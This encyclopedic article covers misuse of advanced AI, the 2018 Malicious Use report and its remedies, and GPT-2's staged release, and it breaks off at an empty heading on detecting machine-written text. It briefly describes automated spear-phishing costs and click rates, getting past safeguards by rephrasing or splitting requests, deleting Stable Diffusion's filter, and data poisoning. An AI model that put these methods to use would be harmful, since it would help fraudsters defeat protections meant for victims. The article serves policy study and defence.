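# Misuse of Advanced AI and the Proposed Remedies: Secure Hardware, Staged Release and Vetted Access

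## What misuse of AI means, and where it can be stopped

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm a person, a group or a society. For example, fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to trick company executives into transferring millions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Early writing on AI's social effects dealt mostly with unintended harms, such as biased algorithms. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) instead surveyed threats of deliberate harm and proposed remedies, including secure computer hardware and limits on access to dangerous systems. Companies and governments have since tried some of these remedies, but researchers still disagree about how much harm each one prevents.

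### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that people disagree about what is harmful (what one government calls policing, another may call repression) and limit their discussion to cases that most people would condemn.

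Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Nobody intends the harm when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes, which is a mistake, or when a model works towards a goal its operators never set, which researchers call misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the three because they need different remedies. Ordinary testing removes much of the danger from mistakes because no adversary is working against the fix, whereas a fraudster misusing a model will look for a way round any fix.

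Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, and might make it worse, because a model that does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods that don't raise this risk are possible in principle.

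Technology can also do damage when it works as designed and its users mean well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although nobody had misused the railways. Brundage and colleagues exclude such effects from their study, along with mass unemployment and races in which rivals cut back on safety. These harms cannot always be separated from misuse, because commercial pressure can contribute to both. In Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, the car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would look bad beside competitors' cars. The same pressure can lead a company to release a model before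 protecting it against fraudsters.

### Weights, access and safeguards

Most abilities that help an attacker also help other people, which makes them dual-use. For example, a program that searches software for security flaws can help a thief break in or help a company repair the flaws first. The problem is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because each one has so many abilities.

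Who can control a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-5 on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, an arrangement known as hosted access. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights.

A model's host can monitor what users ask for and close accounts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer who publishes the weights cannot see how people use the model and cannot recall copies. In return, hospitals can run the model without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study its internal workings. Running the largest open-weight models still takes hardware, money and skill, which limits who benefits. For the same reason,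 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes their misuse risk mainly to well-resourced actors.

Safeguards are measures that make a model or service refuse, block or detect harmful use. For example, a safeguard may make a chatbot refuse to write a blackmail letter. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of closed models often combine training, classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules. A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anderljung and Hazell imagine an image filter that allows a request for a horse lying in red liquid but blocks one that mentions the breast stroke. Filters have improved since 2023, but Bengio and colleagues find that users can still sometimes get harmful answers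 by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Attackers can get around safeguards much more easily when a model's weights are open. In early versions of the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. A model can answer a dangerous question without giving any uplift. Researchers might measure uplift by giving one group a model and a search engine, giving another group only the search engine, and comparing their work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits uplift in hacking into three kinds: attacks succeed more often, attackers launch more of them, or attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims.

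The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what exists without it. A model that repeats a fact already printed in an encyclopaedia adds little. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to name the threat and the attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence of added risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. They found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open model to one person's likeness and run it on a laptop, and existing copies could not be recalled.

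That first verdict, from February 2024, is now dated because it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also point out that the method itself has a weakness, because each release can add an acceptably small risk to the one before while the total risk keeps growing.

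### The chain from model to harm

Several things have to happen before a model's capabilities lead to harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" of three stages (capabilities, harm and response), while *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes four (development, use, initial harm and wider impact). The version below separates building a model, getting access to it and using it, because different remedies apply at each stage.

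| Link | What happens | Remedies that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A developer trains a model that can do the harmful task | Removing harmful material from training data; chips that report or limit their use |
| Access | An attacker opens an account, downloads the weights or steals them | Staged release; vetted access; hardware that guards the weights |
| Assistance | The model does part of the attacker's work | Training to refuse; misuse classifiers; closing accounts |
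| Attack | The attacker acts against a victim | Policing; control of other things the attack needs, such as chemicals |
| Outcome | Defences hold or fail | Hardened targets, such as repaired software and better login checks |

Secure hardware occupies two rows because the term covers two kinds of design. Some designs protect a model from theft, for instance by running it in a part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read (confidential computing). Others, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions in a chip or its firmware that report or limit how people use the chip. These could stop a banned buyer from training or running a model.

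Staged release means releasing a model in steps, to more users or in larger versions, with time between steps to study the effects. With vetted access, the provider opens a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, a hospital's security team might get a model that finds security flaws, which an anonymous customer cannot use. Policing happens mainly after misuse has occurred, though the prospect of arrest also deters it. Policing is harder when automation makes attackers harder to identify, as Brundage and colleagues expected it would, and easier when a provider can trace a message to the account that produced it.

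Restrictions early in the chain can also block honest users. A request for the best ways to break into a network may come from an attacker or from the network's security staff, and a model's developer often cannot tell which. Police and victims see more of the facts later. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer late measures, but favour early restrictions where later defences are weak, where the possible harm is very large, or where the restriction hardly affects honest users. They give nuclear weapons as an example of weak defence. Almost nothing stops a missile, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.

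They turn this into a calculation that, in simplified form, multiplies three ratios: misuses to honest uses, the harm of one misuse to the benefit of one honest use, and the share of misuses stopped to the share of honest uses stopped. A result above 1 favours the restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 requests for honest marketing emails for every request for a fraudulent one, and that a filter stops 80 per cent of the fraudulent requests and 2 per cent of the honest ones. The filter then blocks 25 honest emails for every fraudulent one. If a fraudulent email does 50 times as much harm as an honest one does good, the result is 2 and the filter is worth having. If it does only 10 times as much, the result is 0.4 and the filter does more harm than good.

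### An example: phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people give up passwords or money. Mass phishing sends the same text to many people and rarely succeeds. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its recipient, succeeds far more often, but someone has to research each target and write to them. Brundage and colleagues predicted that automation would weaken this trade-off between scale and success.

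The success of a phishing email depends strongly on its message, even without AI. In an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates, reviewed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a threat to students' course registration drew clicks from 37.3 per cent of recipients, compared with 13.3 per cent across all the messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could tailor emails to their targets, using 101 volunteers divided into four groups. Generic phishing drew clicks from 12 per cent, while emails written by human experts and fully automated emails each drew clicks from 54 per cent. Researching and writing to one target took about 34 minutes by hand, and the automated system did it for about four cents.

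The groups held only about 25 people each, and the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, so the tie between people and machine is rough. Not every click leads to a loss, either. Heiding and colleagues had to borrow a figure from marketing for the share of clicks that bring in money. At their middle value, 2.35 per cent, an American who wrote expert emails would earn about $31 an hour less than in an average job, while one who automated the work would earn about $66 more. The cost advantage is the firmer result. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a message lower still, at $0.002 to $0.004.

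What a remedy is worth depends on how many victims it spares, which companies' usual tests do not show. Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds leave risk itself unmeasured, so nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it. They multiply four factors instead:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

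Without the last factor, the formula gives the number of victims. Imagine 100 attackers; all the figures in this example are invented. An attacker who uses mass phishing sends 100,000 messages a month and one in 10,000 succeeds, which makes 10 victims. An attacker who writes each message by hand sends 250 a month and one in 50 succeeds, which makes 5. An attacker with a model sends 10,000 tailored messages a month at the handwritten success rate, which makes 200. Attackers without the model fall back on mass phishing.

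| Case (invented figures) | Victims in year 1 | Victims in year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attacker has the model | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| All have it, no remedy | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Half the attackers lose access | 126,000 | 126,000 |
| Tailored messages succeed half as often | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Access comes six months late | 126,000 | 240,000 |
| Six months late, and defenders use the time to halve success | 66,000 | 120,000 |

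Halving access and halving success work almost equally well here because the formula multiplies the two. The small difference comes from the attackers who go back to mass phishing.

Real attackers would not produce such a neat result. If ten of the hundred send nine-tenths of the messages, and identity checks turn away fifty of the other ninety, about 94 per cent of the tailored messages still go out. Attackers would also respond if their success rate halved. At four cents a message, each could make up the loss by doubling the volume for another $400 a month, unless spam filters or a shortage of fresh sending addresses prevented it. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found no single factor that accounted for most of AI's effect, though they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

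Delay spares as many people in the first year as halving access does. Unlike the other remedies, it spares nobody in the second year unless defenders have used their head start, the time during which they have a capability and attackers do not. They could use it to train filters on the new messages, for example, or to add a login check that a stolen password cannot pass.

Access restrictions can also end up only delaying misuse. A company may vet every user of its hosted model, but once someone publishes a similarly capable open-weight model, the attackers it turned away can download that instead. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models lead open-weight ones by less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lead at only several months.

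## The 2018 report on malicious use: threats, remedies and audiences

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began as a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its chairs were Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two institutes that studied threats to humanity's survival. The 36 listed participants included academics, staff of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, a researcher from a national-security think tank and someone from an organisation working on biological risk. They discussed possible attacks and defences on the first day, and a smaller group voted on the second day on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The report appeared a year later with 26 authors from 14 institutions. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology,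 paid part of the cost.

The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The published text therefore contains many unattributed objections.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years (by early 2023). They covered attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a self-driving car into a crash, as well as attacks that use AI. They largely left aside AI that outperforms people at everything, but their conclusion mentions the danger of systems so capable and easy to use that an attacker could "just add your own goals".

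### From the properties of AI to three predictions

The forecasts start from six properties of AI. First, AI is dual-use. A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives, so researchers cannot avoid harmful uses simply by choosing harmless projects. Second, AI systems are commonly efficient and scalable. Once trained, they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies let them do it many more times. Third, they can exceed human ability, as they already did at chess and Go. Fourth, they can give an attacker anonymity and psychological distance from the victim. Fifth, they spread quickly, because other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks, although the hardware may be harder to get. Sixth, they have unresolved weaknesses. An attacker can corrupt the data from which a system learns (data poisoning)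 or alter an input so slightly that a person notices nothing but the system misreads it (an adversarial example).

From these properties Brundage and colleagues derived three predictions, all of which assume that nobody builds adequate defences.

Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would expand existing threats. Cheap systems that spread easily let more people carry out attacks, and scalable ones let existing attackers strike more often. Together, these changes make more people worth attacking. A fraudster who spends a day on each victim has to pick rich ones, but one who spends a few cents can try anybody. The report also suggested that anonymity and distance might make people more willing to attack. Its evidence was that military drone operators, who still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This is thin support, since it shows that killing from a distance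 can still be traumatic but leaves open whether removing the trauma would make more people willing to kill.

New threats would appear partly because AI can do things no human attacker can, such as convincingly imitate a stranger's voice or steer every drone in a swarm at once. Attackers could also exploit the AI systems that their victims have begun to use. Altering a few pixels can make a car's software misread a stop sign, and a single attack on an AI system that controls many robots can make them all fail at once.

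Brundage and colleagues also expected the typical attack to become more effective and more finely targeted, because automation weakens the trade-off between scale and success. They expected attacks to be harder to trace, because the attacker need not be present, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems, because those systems would be more widely used.

The reasoning indicates the direction of each change but not its size. For instance, it supports the claim that spear phishing would become more common, but it doesn't show whether attacks would double or increase a hundredfold.

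### Digital, physical and political threats

Brundage and colleagues sorted the threats by whether the attacker harms computer systems, people and physical infrastructure, or a society's politics. They illustrated each kind with invented scenarios, which they did not intend as firm forecasts.

In early 2018, the report identified no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI, but it described demonstrations by security researchers. One team had built a system that wrote tailored tweets and persuaded many users to click on a link. Another had trained a program to alter malicious software until antivirus products missed it. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

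In one digital scenario, developers use neural networks to improve fuzzing, which finds software flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs. Large companies and parts of some Western governments use it to secure their systems. A year or two later, criminal groups in eastern Europe adopt the technique and release WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's devices until they pay €300. Fully updated computers mostly resist it, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household gadgets, and tens of millions of people have to pay. A countermeasure that breaks into infected machines to clean them ruins millions more devices. The defenders' head start of at least a year helps only people whose devices receive security updates.

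The best-known physical scenario is an assassination in Berlin. A cleaning robot enters a ministry's car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots of the same make into a lift, and spends the next day sweeping corridors. When it recognises the finance minister, it drives towards her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, but learn nothing more. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, used this story to argue for requiring owners to register robots. Brundage and colleagues also saw manufacturers and explosives as places to intervene. DJI held about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, so standards imposed on a few manufacturers could reach most buyers, and many countries already controlled explosives.

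Brundage and colleagues were more pessimistic about physical defences than digital ones. Google can improve one spam filter and protect everyone who uses its email, but an attacker with a drone can strike anywhere. Radar, nets and lasers cost so much that mainly airports, military bases and similar sites could afford them. They therefore expected the gap between attack and defence to widen in the near term.

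In the political scenario, a man named Avinash, angry about corruption, writes long posts online and orders materials for a protest sign, along with smoke bombs. Police arrest him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, and an officer tells him that he cannot argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. He could argue with it, because most of the people such a system flags may be innocent. In a hypothetical city of ten million people with a hundred real plotters, a system that errs once in a thousand cases would flag about ten thousand innocent people.

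Brundage and colleagues thought that cost had so far limited this kind of surveillance. Many authoritarian governments could collect data on most citizens but could not afford to use it efficiently, and AI would make the analysis cheap. In democracies they worried more about forged video and about messages tailored to the people most easily swayed. People had already begun making forged videos known as deepfakes in late 2017, using face-swapping software to put others' faces into pornographic films, and websites including Reddit had started to remove them. Vice, which had broken the story, reported that the makers had adapted a free machine-learning library from Google. Brundage and colleagues judged that the crackdown had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less skilled users.

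Biological weapons are almost absent from these threats, and no scenario involves using AI to design or make a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues discuss biology as a model for governance, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists supported a moratorium on certain genetic experiments, and the later dispute over how much to publish about experiments that make organisms more dangerous. They briefly mention weapons of mass destruction, calling an attack on facilities that hold them the largest-scale category of harm and also the least likely.

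### What they asked of each audience

Workshop participants feared a vicious circle. Policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules. Researchers might stay out of the discussion for fear that talk of misuse would damage their field's reputation, cut its funding or bring early regulation, and policymakers would then understand even less. The first two recommendations aim to break this circle by getting policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and getting researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. The third asks the wider AI community to borrow good practice from fields with more experience of dual use, such as computer security, and the fourth asks it to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

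Four research areas go with the recommendations: learning from cybersecurity, trying different degrees of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technical and policy solutions. Sorted by who would have to act, the main requests look like this:

| Audience | Main request | Ideas for further study |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | Work with technical researchers; avoid impeding research unless the benefit is commensurate | Monitor computing hardware; decide whether data poisoning counts as hacking; consider liability for developers; require bots to identify themselves |
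| Researchers | Weigh misuse when choosing projects; contact those affected when they foresee harm | Assess risks before publishing; report flaws in AI systems privately; teach ethics to students |
| Companies | Join the discussion; test their own systems by attacking them | Pay outsiders who find flaws; build secure chips; offer capabilities without releasing the code |

The report's requests to companies are scattered, and no recommendation is addressed mainly to them, though they would have to carry out much of what the research areas propose. Red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, is the only imported practice that participants called clearly valuable. They were much more doubtful about formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) because modern AI systems are so complex.

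Brundage and colleagues also advised policymakers to avoid export controls on AI, or to use them very cautiously. Governments had tried to control encryption software this way, with poor results. They might default to the same controls for AI because, like encryption, it consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and can protect people as well as harm them.

### Secure hardware

Appendix B, the longest part of the discussion of remedies, sets out proposals with questions and objections. Its case for secure hardware begins with the fact that developers had started to train and run AI on specialised processors. Redesigning a specialised chip is easier than making every computer in the world secure.

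One design would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off a chip unless the chip first deleted the original, so the number of copies would stay fixed. Brundage and colleagues thought this would be useful for a model that could do great harm if misused. The scheme would fail, however, if even one copy reached an ordinary computer's memory.

Other designs would restrict who could use a chip, or record what it did so that an auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues also considered the tamper-proof chips used in cryptography, which reveal interference or hide their layout from anyone who opens them. Such a chip could stop a thief from extracting a model from stolen hardware. A company could also build a safety rule into a chip that stopped working when anyone altered it, so that outsiders would not have to rely on the company's word that it followed the rule.

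The report raised practical objections to secure hardware. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and the authors knew of nobody who had developed one for AI. Buyers might not pay more without a subsidy or a legal requirement, and it was unclear who could enforce a requirement on manufacturers in many countries. A manufacturer, or anyone else with control over the supply chain, could also plant a hidden weakness in a chip and use it for spying or sabotage. This is a problem for the whole idea, because a government that relies more on chips to enforce rules also has to place more trust in whoever makes them.

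Another proposal was to track where the world's computing hardware is, as inspectors track nuclear material. People could use a public or partly public register to estimate who could mount large attacks or defences, and governments would need something like it before they could enforce limits on how chips are used. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it should include video game consoles, which then held a large share of the world's computing power, and whether publishing the figures might start a wasteful race to own the most hardware. Between 2024 and 2026, engineers and legislators developed these early ideas into proposals for chips that report their location or limit how they can be used.

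### Risk assessment before publication

In 2018, AI researchers published most of their work openly, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues proposed that researchers in areas of special concern first consider what would happen if the capability became widely available, and then decide how much to publish.

The report treats openness as a scale. At one end is a vague description of an achievement, which only a skilled team with plenty of computing power could reproduce. Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, demands less skill. At the other end are the source code, the trained model and a tutorial, which even a beginner can use. Researchers were already choosing points in between, for example by releasing code without the settings that make it work well, or by leaving out one component of the system. Each step towards openness makes the work usable by less skilled people, including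 attackers as well as students, doctors and small companies.

Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which a company named Lyrebird was about to sell. Criminals could use it for fraud, and propagandists could use it to make fake recordings. Security staff could also use it to test whether their coworkers would fall for a cloned voice, so Brundage and colleagues saw some value in openness even in this case.

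The proposal was based on a practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the manufacturer first and publishes after an agreed time, when a repair is ready. For AI, an institution would hold back a result until safety measures existed, and would record who made the discovery so that the researchers kept the credit. But the analogy has limits, and Brundage and colleagues themselves asked what the equivalent of a repair would be for AI systems. The cloned voice, for example, exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a manufacturer can't fix with an update.

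Brundage and colleagues also warned that withholding work slows research and obstructs legitimate uses. The harm might be small if researchers held back only a few papers, as in biotechnology, but if withholding became common, the field would need new institutions to settle disputes. Companies might cite misuse when they wanted to keep an advantage over competitors, so Brundage and colleagues asked anyone who withheld work to give reasons in public. They were also unsure whether anyone could predict which capabilities criminals would abuse. Even a good decision to withhold work might gain little time, because researchers reproduced each other's algorithms so quickly.

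*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and describes a continuing discussion of disclosure norms in the field, with some researchers calling for more restraint in releasing code.

### Central access and trusted sharing

Brundage and colleagues called hosted access under licence terms "central access licensing". Companies were already using it for services such as image recognition. The provider can forbid harmful uses and sue those who break the rules. It can also limit how fast each customer sends requests, which hampers attacks that depend on volume, such as automated spear phishing.

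Charging for each request might have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues compared this with old proposals to require a small amount of computation for every email sent, which would barely affect ordinary users but might make spamming unprofitable. They also cited a 2004 critique of those proposals, "Proof-of-work proves not to work".

Central access raised more objections than the other remedies. An attacker can send a model many requests, study the answers and build an imitation. Well-meaning researchers lose the chance to examine the technology. A provider may be unable to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. If customers run their own private systems on the provider's computers, it may have no right to inspect them. Central access also works only while outsiders cannot build an equivalent system, and Brundage and colleagues expected cheaper computing to make building one easier.

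Their most serious objection was that putting powerful AI services in a few hands makes misuse by those organisations, or by their employees, more dangerous. A provider might also install a backdoor without its customers' knowledge. Some people at the workshop thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues had excluded such wider effects from their study, so they recorded this view without weighing it against the benefit. Yet concentration of power matters for their own political scenario, because a police force that wants to flag people like Avinash may be the provider's customer, or may run the system itself.

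The fourth remedy was to share a dangerous capability only with trusted parties. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks through industry groups, and AI developers could do the same with, for example, tools that find software flaws. Members would have to show they had good safety and security routines, or agree to random inspections by one another or by an outside agency. Several organisations could then study the capability, which would give some of the benefit of open publication. If they concluded it was harmless, they would publish it.

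The authors raised more questions about this remedy than objections to it. They did not know what should qualify an organisation as trustworthy, how competitors would come to trust each other, or whether the rules should cover informal notes as well as code and papers. One idea for attracting members was to provide shared computers for certain experiments. In 2025–2026 companies adopted a version of this remedy by holding models back and vetting who could use them.

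### The balance between attack and defence

Brundage and colleagues declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would win in general, but they thought defenders probably would where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the interests of those who must pay for it. Software companies, for instance, have good reason to find flaws in their own products before criminals do.

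By the same rule, governments and large corporations would buy good defences because they have the most to lose. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would be left more exposed. They would depend on protection built into the products they already used, most likely by the largest technology companies, which would gain data and power in return. People would also be harder to protect than machines, because nobody can repair a person's susceptibility to targeted lies. Brundage and colleagues thought that without significant effort, the result could be continuing low- to medium-level attacks and eroding trust.

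*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also makes only modest claims for remedies that restrict access. Limiting the spread of code would probably not fully prevent misuse on its own, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. The report describes combining several measures as a more promising way to reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

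The 26 authors admitted that they still disagreed on many points, and that only more data on real attacks and responses would resolve many of these disagreements. They argued that governments and researchers should take precautions anyway. This is reasonable for the mild steps they recommended, such as experiments with publication rules, because a failed experiment is easy to end. The argument is weaker for rebuilding the world's AI chips, but they did not use it for that.

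### How critics received it

The report reached a wide public. The New York Times (2018) covered it on the day of publication, and Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported it to insurers two months later. The publicity was more alarming than the text. A University of Cambridge press statement used the phrase "clear and present danger", while the authors called their work exploratory and avoided highly specific proposals that might prove unworkable. Simonite (2018), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, described the threats as a "sometimes lurid laundry list".

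The organisations that published the report stressed different parts of it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote mainly about the danger of running important AI systems on insecure computers. In OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), three of the co-authors singled out risk assessment before publication and selective sharing. They mentioned neither secure hardware nor central access licensing, although OpenAI later based its own business on hosted access.

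Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the report overstated the danger. He argued in Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* that criminals succeed because organisations neglect basic security, and that developing AI takes a long, expensive investment that criminals usually can't afford. He expected no substantial change in digital risks for at least five years. He was right that attackers often need nothing sophisticated. But his point about cost applies only if criminals must develop AI themselves, and Brundage and colleagues had based their forecast on how easily attackers could get hold of other people's work. Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment later showed how cheap such an attack could become.

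A writer for the technology site GigaOm made a more damaging criticism in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018). Security professionals calculate risk from probability and impact, the writer pointed out, whereas Brundage and colleagues mostly called things "plausible". Their report has 38 pages on what could go wrong and 15 on prevention. Brundage and colleagues could have replied that nobody can count attacks that have not yet happened, but without even rough estimates, a minister with a limited budget could not tell whether to spend it on secure chips, drone defences or better login checks. Murray and colleagues' formula is a later attempt to provide such estimates for cyberattacks.

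Other critics doubted that the remedies could work. One told Silicon Republic, in *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), that uses of AI cannot be regulated because nobody can anticipate them, and complained that the report had not separated the misuses of personal data that the law can address from those it cannot. Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason sympathised with the warning but thought that policymakers and scientists almost never act so early.

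The sharpest dispute was over openness. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in E-Commerce Times' *AI’s Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report* that the proposals could slow AI development by abandoning a model of innovation that had worked. He also said few people were trying to use AI for harm. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* gave a similar warning. Having few attackers is not very reassuring if automation lets each do the work of hundreds. The harm to research is harder to dismiss, and the report had acknowledged it, but neither side could say how large it was or how much misuse a delay would prevent. A year later, OpenAI tried such a delay, releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages.

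## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in the same style. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had proposed assessing risks before publication.

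OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses that OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. GPT-2 was erratic. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. OpenAI was more worried about the falling cost of producing fakes in bulk than about any single fake.

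### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (roughly, weights). The larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI released the smallest first. It released the largest on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---:|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes; part of the training data; a simple detector |
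| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report |

OpenAI released the small model in February without presenting it as the first of a series. It said it was not sure the decision was right and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the staged plan, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that holding it back would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss publication rules.

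OpenAI's reasons for continuing the release changed. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter model much less risky than the full one and thought many groups could already train something similar. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

### Partners, forums and readers

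*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between releases. It formed research partnerships with Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Under OpenAI's model-sharing agreement, partners could use GPT-2 only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds.

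This was a small trial of the selective sharing proposed in 2018. The agreements took extensive negotiation, and each additional partner made a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, as some genetics databases do. The partnerships also let OpenAI choose who examined its product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board pick the early users, so that auditors would not have to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

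OpenAI also watched websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, from people with little apparent technical understanding, but no sign of anyone writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. But watching forums reveals little about states or sophisticated criminals, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI's statement in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" was therefore reassuring mainly about amateurs.

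Terrorism researchers at Middlebury tested what a more determined user could do by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2, or training them further, on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing. Each copy produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology it was trained on. One far-right sample argued against Christianity for several lines, apparently because a manifesto in the training text included such arguments in order to rebut them.

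Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, which OpenAI reported in August, 72 per cent of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked out the better samples, and a large disinformation campaign might not have the staff to do that.

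Kreps and McCain then ran a test in which no person selected the stories. The three larger versions of GPT-2 each generated 300 stories, all continuing the first sentence of the same report about a seized North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each. They rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

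The difference between the two largest models' scores was not statistically significant, and OpenAI counted this in favour of releasing the full model. The final step looked small because the full model scored only 0.19 points above the one released in August, but it scored 0.84 above the one released in May. Bengio and colleagues later described this weakness in marginal-risk reasoning, in which each release is judged only against the previous one.

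### Detecting machine-written text

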